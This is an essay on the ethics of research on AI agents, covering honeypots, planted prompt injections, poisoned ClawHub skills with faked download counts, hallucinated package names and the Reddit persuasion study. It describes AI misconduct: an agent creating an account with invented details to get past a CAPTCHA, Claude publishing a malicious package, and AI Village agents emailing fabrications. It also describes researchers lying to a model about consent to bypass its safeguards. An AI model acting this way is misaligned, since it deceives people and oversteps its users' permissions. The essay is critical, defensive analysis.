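Planted instructions no longer work well for getting agents to reveal which model they run on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) let agents attack a test server containing an instruction to report their model. In 30 runs with five models, no agent named its own model. The agents recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs the team could assess, they also concluded the server was a trap.

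The same team had more success with a server that required every visitor to name its model before fulfilling its request. The agent gave the right name in 14 of 15 runs. Some decoys also required a written explanation, such as a plan for undoing a system change, because models differ in word choice. By combining the declared name with the writing style, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, out of four candidates in 92% of runs.

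Attackers can tell their agents to lie about which model they run on. When Pasquini and colleagues gave agents this instruction, they named their model correctly in only 8% of runs, compared with 95% without it. The model could still be identified from its writing style in 77% of the runs in which the agent lied. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the laboratory, although a small public deployment has recorded some real attacks by agents.

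Defenders could use such methods to track an attacker's tools across incidents. However, knowing which model and harness made a connection does not reveal who sent the agent or why, because the same model might be stealing passwords for one person and comparing train fares for another.

That uncertainty is a strong reason not to retaliate. Pasquini and colleagues describe earlier systems that turn an attacking agent against its operator's computer or plant files that run code there. They warn that such tactics can amount to hacking back, which many countries prohibit. The computer may also belong to another of the attacker's victims.

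### Sites that only the researchers' agents were meant to visit

Researchers can be sure what is visiting a site if they send the agents themselves. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website can recognise an AI agent from technical details of its connection and browser. The researchers built ten sites, nine with defences against bots, and launched 1,449 visits. Six AI agents, including OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent, made 1,079 of these. The rest came from older automated tools and from the researchers, who had consented to provide human visits for comparison. Using all the technical details together, they could identify the type of visitor with 99.3% accuracy.

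The university hosting the sites approved the experiments. The researchers used a random domain name and did not advertise the sites, so that people would be unlikely to find them. They also left the sites open for about three months when they were not running tests. Search engines, crawlers and security scanners visited, but the researchers saw no visits that clearly matched any of the six agents. Leaving a site unadvertised protects strangers, but researchers seem to learn very little from it about the agents those people use.

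The researchers' own agents occasionally left the test sites. Some left after failing to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. One, called Skyvern, went to the website of the company that makes the puzzle and tried to open an account with made-up details. The researchers monitored the agents, checked that they were not harming the outside sites, and were ready to stop them. They describe such cases as extremely rare.

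Researchers can usually block outgoing connections in a laboratory, but they could not do so for Skyvern and ChatGPT Agent, which ran on their providers' computers. Watching these agents was therefore a necessary precaution. The researchers could also have given narrower instructions. In 222 visits, the prompt allowed agents to use outside puzzle-solving services and techniques for getting around the defences, which made them more likely to involve somebody else's website.

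The study also shows why publishing visitors' IP addresses is risky. Two of the agents, Skyvern and the cloud version of BrowserUse, mostly connected through residential proxies, which relay traffic through household internet connections. A log of their visits would contain the IP addresses of households that had nothing to do with the agents' tasks.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) used a different safeguard to study how AI search services retrieve web pages. They used two public websites that contained only invented text and unique codes. They asked the services about particular pages and put a tag in each address to identify the requests their questions caused. Unrelated visitors also appeared in the logs, but the researchers analysed only the tagged requests.

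Their review board confirmed that the study involved no human data and did not need review. Unlike the similar decisions about Encore and the Linux patches, this one is easy to defend. The researchers asked every question themselves, the errors they simulated affected only their own servers, and the one volunteer's account in the study was one they had set up and operated. They could have gone slightly further by deleting the untagged visits, which they had no use for.

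Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answer one user's question with a copy of a page fetched for another. After a page changes, the old text can remain in answers for about 30 minutes at OpenAI and for a day or more at the other two. Chen and colleagues' invented text could do no harm during that time. But if a researcher published a hostile instruction as bait and then removed it, search services might still show it to strangers' agents the next day.

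### A package name that a model invented

Some bait reaches agents because their users' software already points to it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes registering the unclaimed name react-codeshift on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, on 14 January 2026. A language model had apparently invented the name by combining those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

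Eriksen traced the mistake to 47 AI-written skills that someone had added to a public code repository in October 2025. At least two of them told agents to download and run react-codeshift. Other programmers copied the repository, and one translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift, it appeared in 237 repositories.

Eriksen published an empty package and watched npm's download counts. The package got about 74 downloads on the first day, then four, one, three, one and three on the next five days. Unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on their first day, from automated scanners and copying services, and then none. He concluded that the later downloads came from agents following the faulty skills.

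That is a reasonable interpretation, but the download counts cannot prove it. A person might have copied the command from one of the files, and one user could account for several downloads. Eriksen could have found out more by including a script that reported each computer's name and the program that had started the installation. But the added precision would not have justified running his own code on strangers' machines to satisfy his curiosity.

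The earlier case of huggingface-cli involved far more downloads. Durnas recounts in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed in early 2024 that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package with this name. He uploaded an empty package under the name as a test, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the mistaken command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Lanyado's test mainly concerned developers who trusted a model's advice, whereas Eriksen was looking for agents that might install a package themselves.

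### Why registering a name can protect people

Nobody in either case agreed to take part, but both registrations probably made people safer. An unused package name usually goes to whoever claims it first. Until Eriksen claimed react-codeshift, anyone could have published malicious code under that name, and agents with the faulty skill might have run it. Durnas cites unused-imports, a malicious package with a name similar to a real one, which was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February.

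The registration also changed very little for users. Before 14 January, the command failed because the package did not exist. Afterwards, an agent could download the package, but it contained nothing useful, so the user's task was still no further along. Eriksen also had not created the mistake that led agents to the package. By contrast, nobody would have installed O'Reilly's skill if he had not planted it in a marketplace.

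The protection lasts only as long as the researcher looks after the name. Whoever controls the account can replace the empty package with working code, so anyone who stole Lanyado's password could have reached many of the people who trusted huggingface-cli. A researcher who claims a name should secure the account, keep the package empty and, if possible, ask the registry to reserve the name permanently. The researcher should also claim the name before writing about it, as Eriksen did, because a published list of unclaimed names would help attackers.

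Correcting the faulty command at its source also matters, because an agent that keeps trying to install an empty package is safe from that attack but still isn't doing its job. Eriksen told readers how to search for the command and which real tools to use instead.

### Hostile and innocent visitors

The justification for honeypots is that attackers entered without permission and could have stayed away, and that warning them would help them harm others. None of this applies to a woman who asks her agent to find a plumber. Her agent opens a public page, which anyone is allowed to do. She does not know that the page is part of a study, and telling her would not help her harm anyone.

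The model behind an ordinary user's agent may behave exactly like the model behind an attacker's, but the user bears the consequences. Researchers therefore shouldn't apply a rule meant for attackers to every automated visitor. Even an advertised honeypot should be hard to enter by accident. Most people's agents have no reason to guess a stranger's SSH password, so few of them would have spent long on Palisade's servers, whereas the visitors to a page about plumbers would be almost entirely such agents.

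A person who breaks into a server normally intends to, but an agent may get around access controls while carrying out an innocent request, as in the earlier experiments with simulated errors. An agent inside a honeypot may therefore belong to a user who does not know it is there. Recording the visit is still justified, since the owner of any server may record intrusions, but the researcher should not assume that the user is a criminal, and should try to warn them if the logs make that possible.

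### When a page's instructions go beyond observation

Researchers can put many things on a page for agents to encounter, with very different consequences for an innocent user.

| Content of the page | What the researcher can learn | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, with a log of visits | Which agents come, and how often | Little, if the log stays private |
| A form that every visitor must fill in to continue | How the agent writes, and perhaps which model it uses | Some time, the cost of extra model use, and any details the agent enters |
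| An instruction to agents to open another page | Whether agents obey text that they read | The task, if the agent loses its place |
| An instruction to reveal what the agent was told | The user's request and the provider's hidden settings | Privacy |
| An instruction to use another tool, such as email | Whether an attack could reach the user's accounts | Whatever the agent has permission to use |

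A study stops being observational when the researcher adds text meant to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Requiring an agent to fill out a form is a borderline case, and it is no longer observation if the form's only purpose is to extract information from the agent.

A researcher who plants an instruction on a web page is measuring how often agents abandon their users' wishes, and the test produces a positive result only when an agent does this to a user. One could object that every web page tries to influence its visitors. But a shop that wants customers to buy things is offering something the user may want, and the many sites that tell automated visitors to stay away have owners who are entitled to refuse them.

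The researcher cannot see what even a mild instruction interrupts, as in the earlier example of the flight booking. The experiment can also affect the user when the agent refuses the instruction. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, agents that recognised planted text reported it to their operators. An ordinary user who received such a report might think they had been attacked and spend an evening changing passwords.

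Asking an agent for its instructions can expose private information about its user. Reworr and Volkov asked this of visitors to a decoy server, where the answer would have revealed an attacker's aims. If a user's agent complied, its answer might contain a name, an address or the reason for a medical appointment. The researcher would then hold identifiable private information, which would make the user a human subject under the Common Rule, even if the researcher had set out only to count software agents.

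Researchers can answer many of these questions with the private tests, volunteers and collected prompt injections described earlier. If a test has to run on a public site, researchers could make it safer by adapting Chen and colleagues' tags. Chen and colleagues filtered out strangers' visits when they analysed the data, which was enough because their pages were harmless. A researcher who plants an instruction would have to filter earlier, showing the instruction only to requests that carry a secret tag and an ordinary page to everyone else. This design would not measure how often strangers' agents obey, and any experiment meant to find out would need a separate justification.

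## Live attacks on agents that belong to strangers

In 2026 security researchers twice attacked strangers' agents through ClawHub, the marketplace where people get skills for OpenClaw, to see whether the agents would run hostile code. Jamieson O'Reilly carried out the first attack in January, and the security company Silverfort carried out a larger one in March. They used much the same method but treated the people affected very differently.

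### Two hostile skills on one marketplace

O'Reilly's skill, "What Would Elon Do?", promised to help users make decisions like Elon Musk. It also contained a hidden instruction that made the user's agent contact his server. ClawHub displayed each skill's download count, and users tended to take a high count as a sign of safety. O'Reilly used a flaw in the site to raise his skill's count above 4,000. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates the demonstration to 26 January. By O'Reilly's count, 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill in eight hours, and each saw a message that the skill had fooled them. He then withdrew it and later replaced it with a version that does nothing.

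According to MITRE's summary, the skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour. O'Reilly's own script produced nearly all of those downloads, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a count of victims.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes the second experiment. By then ClawHub limited how often one person could raise a download count, but Silverfort's researchers found a way around the limits. They published a skill that let an agent manage Outlook email and meetings, then requested more than 20,000 false downloads for it. The skill reached the top of its category within minutes. Code in the skill, disguised as ordinary usage reporting, sent Silverfort the username and network domain name from each computer where it ran.

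| | O'Reilly, January 2026 | Silverfort, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To warn people that a popular skill can be unsafe | To show how far a malicious skill could spread through a flaw in the download count |
| Deception | A novelty skill with a hidden instruction and a false download count | A work tool with hidden data collection and a false download count |
| Data taken | A signal for each run; no user data, by his account | A username and domain name for each run |
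| Scale | 16 developers in 7 countries | About 3,900 runs in more than 50 cities, some at public companies |
| Duration | Eight hours | Six days |
| Were users told? | Yes, on screen, as soon as the code had run | Silverfort mentions no notice |
| When was the marketplace told? | No date given; the maintainer began fixing flaws quickly | 16 March; the fix took less than a day |
| Commercial interest | Founder of the security firm Dvuln, and later OpenClaw's security adviser | Sells security products, and used the findings to promote a free plugin |

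O'Reilly debriefed users promptly with an on-screen message, but by then it was too late for anyone to refuse. Some users had clicked to approve the connection to his server. *Supply chain compromise via poisoned ClawdBot skill*, Prompt Risk DB's shorter copy of a MITRE case record, describes the skill running in Claude Code, which asked the user before connecting. Users who approved the request were not consenting to an experiment, because the server's address resembled the marketplace's own and the connection looked legitimate and routine.

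O'Reilly's claim about data also needs a small qualification. In the notice he posted in *What Would Elon Do?* as orlyjamie (2026), he explained that the original skill had sent only an anonymous signal to count how often it ran. But he knew which countries the developers were in, so his server had presumably received their IP addresses, though that is still far less than Silverfort took.

### What the researchers left unsaid

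O'Reilly told 404 Media that he had submitted fixes himself because he wanted the project to succeed. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, he compared ClawHub's download counts with fake reviews on Amazon and argued that criminals game any number that people treat as a sign of trust. He did not discuss consent or ethics review in either interview or in his notice on the skill's page, nor did he say there whether anyone at the marketplace knew about the test in advance.

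The researcher could probably have asked Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, before running the test. The researcher says that when he reported flaws, Steinberger engaged immediately and without defensiveness. Steinberger could have known about the test while the users did not, as in the better design for the Linux study, and could have stopped it if something went wrong.

Silverfort's only comment on the ethics of its test is that the payload was "intentionally low-impact and non-destructive". The company doesn't mention consent or outside review, or say whether it notified the people affected, deleted their data or removed the skill. It also doesn't say when the six days began or give a reason for their timing, which needs one either way. If they came before the report of 16 March, Silverfort left open a flaw that took less than a day to fix, and if they ran past that date, it kept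 collecting usernames after ClawHub knew about the problem.

Silverfort and O'Reilly both had something to gain. Silverfort ended its article by recommending ClawNet, its plugin for checking skills, and OpenClaw later appointed O'Reilly as its lead security adviser. The appointment suggests that the project valued his work, although it could not forgive him on behalf of the 16 developers. A commercial interest gives researchers a reason to prefer more victims, because a headline reporting 3,900 attracts more attention than one reporting 16. It does not make a finding false, and companies pay for a lot of useful security research.

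### What harmless code can still do

A benign payload is code that shows an attack would have worked while doing little or no damage. O'Reilly and Silverfort both used one, which made their experiments far less dangerous than the attacks they imitated. But damage is not the only thing that matters to the person whose computer ran the code.

The data Silverfort collected could embarrass people. A username often contains a person's name and a domain name often identifies an employer, so together they can reveal that a particular employee installed an AI agent on a work computer. Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work on AI security at Cisco, warn that employees bring such agents into workplaces without realising the risk. Silverfort may therefore have held a list of people who had broken their employers' rules. A university team with the same data could not easily have told its review board that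 it was studying only software.

Harmless code can also create work for security staff who have to treat it as malicious. Suppose a company's staff notice an unfamiliar skill sending usernames to an unknown server. They cannot know that the server belongs to a well-meaning research team, so they may have to isolate the computer, replace its passwords and find out what else the skill could reach. Silverfort does not report any such response, but it also does not describe a way for people to find out who was behind the skill or report a problem to the team.

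Other security researchers reacted to O'Reilly's demonstration in this way. Chang and colleagues ran his skill through their company's new scanner and called it "functionally malware", without mentioning that it was a demonstration. The label was fair, since the code secretly sent a signal to its author. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, relayed a much more serious claim by the security company GoPlus that the skill stole wallet keys and caused real losses. That claim is unconfirmed and contradicts both O'Reilly's and MITRE's accounts. Still, a developer who had installed the skill and then read the story might well have panicked. O'Reilly's on-screen message and his notice at least gave that person something to check the story against.

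The false download counts affected people who never installed either skill. Publishers of honest Outlook tools on ClawHub lost their place in the search results to a skill with faked downloads. Traces of the deception can also remain after the test ends. SecureClaw's listing of O'Reilly's disarmed version, *What would Elon do*, still showed 4,501 downloads beside a description of the skill as a security demonstration.

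An attack without a payload can be more invasive than either of these. MITRE also records that on 25 January an unnamed researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels, obtained credentials for connected services, and took over an agent by typing requests into its chat. MITRE does not say whose agent it was. If it belonged to a stranger, the researcher went well past the point where a scan should stop, even if nothing was broken.

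### Whether attackers were already there

O'Reilly would have a weak defence if he argued, as researchers who attack live marketplaces often do, that he was only doing what criminals were already doing. The earliest dated malicious skill in OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) is from 27 January, the day after his demonstration, though one undated skill could be older. He did have good reason to expect attackers, since they had exploited other software registries for years, and a warning before the first known thefts is arguably more useful than one afterwards.

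There is little evidence that O'Reilly gave criminals the idea, although the timing makes it possible. Most of the early malicious skills contained instructions to download a fake program that the skill supposedly needed, which was not his method. But a researcher who publicises a working attack on a marketplace has to consider that some readers will copy it before anyone has built a defence.

Criminals were already active on the marketplace when Silverfort ran its test. OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January and several hundred more over the next few days, most of them posing as tools for cryptocurrency traders. For *ClawHavoc*, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and judged 341 of them, about 12%, to be malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, identified only 49, or about 2%, as likely malicious. Both audits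 found a real danger, but they may differ in when they sampled the marketplace and in what they count as malicious, so neither percentage is a settled measure of it.

This makes the defence accurate in Silverfort's case, but it also makes another attack less necessary. If hundreds of malicious skills are already online, researchers can study those, as the auditors did, without exposing anyone to a new one. The presence of real attackers in a marketplace also does not mean that its users have consented to harmless attacks for research.

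### Whether anyone would have acted on a warning

The argument that people respond only to demonstrated harm deserves more respect. OpenClaw was a young project with very little money, and Steinberger complained publicly about researchers who demanded payment for finding flaws in software he gave away. A theoretical warning could easily have been overlooked among the others. O'Reilly's demonstration attracted press coverage within days and helped ordinary users learn that a skill could be used to attack them.

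Even evidence of real theft did not always bring quick action. OpenSourceMalware wrote to the marketplace's administrators and to Steinberger several times before he answered. When it updated its article in early February, most of the malicious files were still available in the project's public repository. If a maintainer has too little help to keep up with reports of actual malware, a more dramatic demonstration with a harmless imitation will mostly add to the backlog.

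According to the security team Unit 42, findings about malicious campaigns published in February prompted the ClawHub marketplace to add automatic scanning of skills. Unit 42 later tested the scanning by looking for malicious skills that had evaded it, so it did not need to upload one of its own. It found five and reported them, and OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts.

Silverfort's report also led to a fix in under 24 hours. The report described the flaw's impact as well as its technical cause, so we can't tell whether the live results made the team work faster. The results seem unlikely to have been essential, because the flaw let anyone set any skill's popularity to any number and the repair appears to have been small. Silverfort could have reported the flaw first and collected evidence from strangers only if the maintainers had refused to act.

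### What 3,900 executions showed

Researchers who expose people without consent should be able to show that they needed to. Three conditions make up a reasonable test of necessity. The attack has to answer a question worth asking, no less intrusive method can answer it, and the researchers expose no more people than the answer requires. Silverfort's conclusion that a criminal could reach thousands of machines rests on five smaller claims, and most of them do not require a stranger's computer:

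1. *Anyone could inflate the download count.* The code for the marketplace was public, so the researchers could have confirmed the flaw on a private copy.
2. *A higher count moved a skill up the search results.* The same private copy would have shown this.
3. *A skill could run hidden code and send data out.* One run on the researchers' own machine was enough.
4. *An agent would choose the skill because of its ranking.* Silverfort tested this by asking its own OpenClaw agent to find an email and calendar tool. The agent chose the hostile skill and gave its high score as the reason.
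5. *Real users would install it.* This is the only claim that depended on other people's behaviour.

O'Reilly had already demonstrated the fifth claim on the same marketplace about seven weeks earlier. Silverfort added useful evidence that the danger reached public companies, using a tool for Outlook that appeals to office workers who might ignore a joke about Elon Musk. However, the first few companies were enough to establish this, and the skill could have reported only that it was on a company's network, without the username of the person who installed it.

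The remaining argument for a long test is that it measures how fast a malicious skill spreads. Silverfort's count of 3,900 executions measures this poorly because a skill runs each time an agent uses it, so one person who schedules a lot of meetings could account for dozens of them. Silverfort could have estimated the number of users from the usernames it had, but it published only the number of runs. It also didn't test a comparison, such as an equivalent skill with a genuine download count, so its results cannot show how many people would have installed the Outlook tool without the false ranking.

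Some of the runs may not have involved a user. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes how Claude, during a security test run by Anthropic, uploaded a malicious package to the real public registry for Python software. The package reached 15 systems in about an hour, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to examine them. Nobody knows how many scanners like this, if any, ran Silverfort's skill.

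An outside researcher could not tell from the public download counts how many people had installed a skill, because anyone could fake them. The marketplace could have helped by comparing its internal records before and after a skill's ranking changed. Researchers could also have asked volunteers to choose among skills in an imitation store, without telling them that the study was about popularity. Even allowing for volunteers' extra caution, comparing high and low download counts would have revealed more about the effect of ranking than Silverfort's uncontrolled test.

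O'Reilly's experiment comes closer to passing the test of necessity. He was studying one new marketplace, and it was not yet obvious that its users would run a stranger's skill. A single download might have come from a curious security researcher, but downloads by 16 developers in seven countries were persuasive evidence, and he stopped there. Silverfort's skill averaged 650 runs a day, or 16 about every 35 minutes, and the company kept it going for six days.

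### Misspelled packages

Ten years earlier, Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, had run a similar experiment on software registries, with many more victims. He studied typosquatting, which means registering a name that people are likely to type by mistake. Tschacher (2016) reported in *Typosquatting package managers* that he uploaded 214 packages with such names to registries for three programming languages. Computers at 17,289 IP addresses, some in US government and military networks, installed one and ran his code. At least 43.6% ran it with administrator rights, so a real attacker could have done almost anything to those computers.

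The code warned users that they had probably made a mistake, suggested the package they had meant to install, and linked to further information. This was a better debriefing than many approved studies provide, because it helped people when they needed it. But the code had already sent details such as the operating system and a list of installed software to a university server before the warning appeared.

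Tschacher described this as non-personal information, but he also collected more intrusive data. On many computers his code searched the history of commands the user had typed and sent back the ones that installed Python packages. He learned which other mistakes in package names were common from the histories of 1,454 machines. Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, writes that Tschacher registered some of these mistaken names for the second phase of the experiment, so he used data from the first group of victims to find more victims. Edge also reports that the operators of the Python registry, PyPI, were fairly tolerant of the study but asked him to stop collecting command histories. Their request improved the study, but Tschacher should have given them the chance to make it before the study began.

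According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, Tschacher had no permission from the computers' owners. He argued that only running code on other people's systems could show how serious the threat was. He did need to run code to learn what share of those systems ran it with administrator rights, but not to learn how often people mistype a package name. When someone requests a package that doesn't exist, the registry records the failed request, and Tschacher himself recommended that operators use these records to block risky names. With the operators' help, he could have counted many of these mistakes without running any code.

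Tschacher's figures also show why researchers should count victims carefully. His server received 45,334 requests from 17,289 computers, largely because Python's installer ran the code twice. He concluded that he could have controlled 8,552 computers with administrator rights, but 43.6% of 17,289 is only about 7,500. He seems to have applied the percentage to a larger total that counted some computers more than once.

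The demonstration affected 17,289 addresses but did not get the gap closed. More than a year later, in September 2017, Slovakia's National Security Office announced that it had found malicious packages on PyPI with names resembling those of well-known ones. This is a reason to doubt that exposing more people reliably produces a better response.

### Companies that agreed to an attack

Alex Birsan found a way to run code inside large companies with their permission. He used a method called dependency confusion, which exploits the internal packages that companies use to build their software. An attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as an internal one, and the company's computers may fetch the public one by mistake. Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) rightly puts "attack" in quotation marks when describing Birsan's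 work. Birsan wrote in *Dependency Confusion* (2021) that every organisation he targeted had allowed security testing, either through a public bug bounty programme or by private agreement. A bug bounty programme invites outsiders to look for flaws under published rules and pays them for what they find.

Birsan informed the companies, which included Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, and some paid him as much as $40,000, according to Laptop Mag's *Someone hacked into Apple, Microsoft and PayPal*. In his blog entry *10th February 2021*, Willison (2021) put the total at more than $130,000. Birsan had a financial interest too, but the organisations that bore the risk paid him, and they had set the terms.

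This permission is a better justification than a marketplace's, because a company that agrees to a test of its own network will suffer if something goes wrong. It also suited the method, since a package with a company's internal package name would run mostly on that company's computers. Birsan could therefore choose his targets in a way that Tschacher could not. But the companies could not consent for the registries that hosted the packages, and a company that invites people to look for flaws may not anticipate a particular test.

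Researchers could do something similar with agents if a company whose staff use OpenClaw agreed to a test. They could offer the hostile skill only in that company's internal catalogue. Employees would not know when the test was coming, but their employer could limit what their agents could reach and have someone ready to respond. This would not show how hobbyists behave at home, since no employer can agree on their behalf.

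### The Torpig takeover

Researchers sometimes gain control of strangers' computers by taking them over from criminals. In January 2009 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details and passwords. The infected computers regularly checked new web addresses for instructions, and the researchers worked out some of these addresses and registered them before the criminals did. For ten days the stolen data went to the researchers, as Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) described in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*.

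For those ten days, the researchers controlled about 180,000 computers that others had infected. They kept much of the stolen data away from the thieves, but they were also receiving the owners' passwords themselves. Their two rules were to run the botnet in a way that minimised harm to its victims, and to collect enough information to notify those affected and help put things right.

The team followed the first rule by doing very little. Its server sent each infected computer a reply that kept it in contact with the researchers, because a computer that received no valid reply would have contacted an address the criminals controlled. The researchers could have sent new settings that might have stopped the program from targeting bank websites, but they decided not to because they could not predict the effect on an important machine, such as a hospital server. O'Reilly and Silverfort knew just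 as little about the computers their skills would reach, and an agent's response to an instruction is harder to predict than an ordinary program's.

The takeover also produced a much better count than most live studies do, because each infected machine sent an identifier. Counting IP addresses would have given about 1.2 million, nearly seven times the number of infected computers, because many home connections change address often. Collecting the identifiers intruded on the victims' privacy, but it also helped the researchers trace people who needed a warning.

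To follow the second rule, the researchers worked with internet providers, banks and law enforcement, including the FBI, to get the information to the victims. They had received details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, so starting with the banks was practical. Silverfort also had data that could have helped it reach people. A domain name is often enough to find a company's security team, which could have used a username to work out whose computer to check.

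## Experiments that send agents out among people who did not agree

In the attacks on ClawHub, strangers were running the agents and researchers supplied the hostile code. Researchers can also run an agent themselves and let it approach strangers, who may not use AI at all and may never learn they dealt with a program. Some teams did this deliberately to see how well an agent handles the outside world or how people respond to it. Other teams meant to test only the agent, but it reached people they had not planned to involve.

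### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. University of Zurich researchers wanted to know how well language models could do this. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts without disclosing that AI had written them, as Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The technology news site The Decoder put the total at 1,783 comments.

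The forum lets people mark a reply that has changed their view, so the researchers could use these marks to measure success. For some replies, a model first read the person's Reddit history and guessed characteristics such as age, race, gender, politics and location. A model then wrote an argument to suit that person. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content. But the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that their published plan allowed them to do this shortly after a comment appeared, so a harmful comment could have been online before they checked it.

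The instructions barred the model from lying about facts but let it make up a persona with past experiences. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A rape survivor might have replied to the first of these with their own story, thinking that another survivor would read it. Checking the wording of each comment could not have prevented this, because the deception was about who was speaking.

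In the prompt for profiling users, the researchers also told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though none had. Trott presumes the researchers did this to get around the model's safeguards. If so, they disabled one of the few remaining checks on what they were doing to people who could not object.

### What the ethics committee advised

This study clearly had human subjects, whereas review boards had concluded that Encore and the Linux patches did not. The university's ethics committee considered the plan exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The advice was not binding, and the researchers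 posted undisclosed AI content even though the forum banned it.

The researchers also changed their plan after the review. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, write that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval for replies tailored to individuals. The US Common Rule requires a board to approve such a change before researchers make it, unless the change removes an immediate hazard. The change mattered because the researchers were then profiling people as well as deceiving them.

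The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators, volunteers who would have refused to allow the study, then did much of the debriefing. Ordinary members learned of the experiment in late April 2025, when the moderators posted an announcement after more than a month of correspondence with the team, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The moderators also listed the accounts so members could check whether they had argued with one.

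When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and the findings important. It said blocking publication was outside its remit, and later promised a stricter review process. Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish.

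### Whether the Reddit study justified the deception

The researchers' best argument was that people who use AI to manipulate others will not disclose it, so an experiment that discloses the AI cannot measure the danger. They had also chosen a forum where people ask to hear opposing arguments, so persuasion was less intrusive there than it would be in most places. They said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions and that the findings could help platforms defend themselves.

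Trott agrees that AI persuasion is a serious problem, but he argues that if it is dangerous enough to justify the study, the researchers cannot also assume that their own use of it "did little harm". He adds that the difficulty of running a realistic experiment with consent does not show that the experiment is worth running without it. The researchers needed to explain which benefits they expected and why those outweighed the harm, and he found no such analysis.

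The harm to the forum is hard to measure. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust. Casey Fiesler, who had surveyed Twitter users about research on their posts, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Her description seems too strong compared with the medical scandals that led to the *Belmont Report*, but she was right to object to calling the study low-risk.

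The study's scientific value was also uncertain. In its draft, the team claimed that its AI comments had changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. Alpert and Adams object that the design did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the accounts the AI persuaded may also have been run by AI.

OpenAI had already used the same forum to test persuasion without deceiving its members. It worked from a downloaded copy of the discussions and recruited testers to evaluate arguments. This method measures how convincing an argument seems to a reader, but not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind.

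A study could come closer to that by recruiting people to debate their real opinions and telling them that some replies would come from AI, without saying which. The Common Rule's exemption for harmless behavioural experiments covers a design like this, because it permits deception if participants have agreed in advance to be misled. Participants might be more suspicious than usual, which would probably make the AI look less persuasive than it is. The researchers could have asked the moderators about such a design. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

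### Thank-you emails from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025. Each agent has a computer and an email account. The agents talk in a group chat and work for hours a day on goals the organisers choose. Visitors to the website can replay what the agents did. The organisers want to know how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or arranging an event.

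Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four of the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so well under 300 of the emails can have reached anyone. The organisers described this in a blog post in November but left the agents able to send more.

For Christmas Day, the organisers set the goal "Do random acts of kindness". An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Rob Pike's email address in a public record of his work and sent him six paragraphs of thanks. Pike helped create the Go programming language, and the agent had already written to the creators of two other languages. Pike responded that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traced the sequence through the project's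 public logs, removing Pike's email address before quoting them.

The email warned Pike that conversations with the system were public by default. He could choose not to reply, but the message to him was already part of a public exhibit. The email was signed with the model's name, and some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. Clearly naming the organisation responsible would have been more useful to recipients than naming the model.

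Willison thought the organisers' November post, which discussed the errors in the emails, missed the point. He objected to agents sending unsolicited email to strangers without a person reviewing it first, since even an accurate email would have taken the recipient's time. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. He expected the emails had wasted very little time, but acknowledged that the organisers should have acted when the agents first wrote to charities. The organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

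A single unwanted thank-you note is a small imposition, and Binksmith was probably right about the time it took. But he also said the reaction was more negative than the organisers would have predicted. Researchers are poor judges of what strangers will tolerate, as the Princeton and Radboud team found when its emails frightened the owners of small websites. The organisers could have gauged the reaction with little effort by asking a few likely recipients beforehand.

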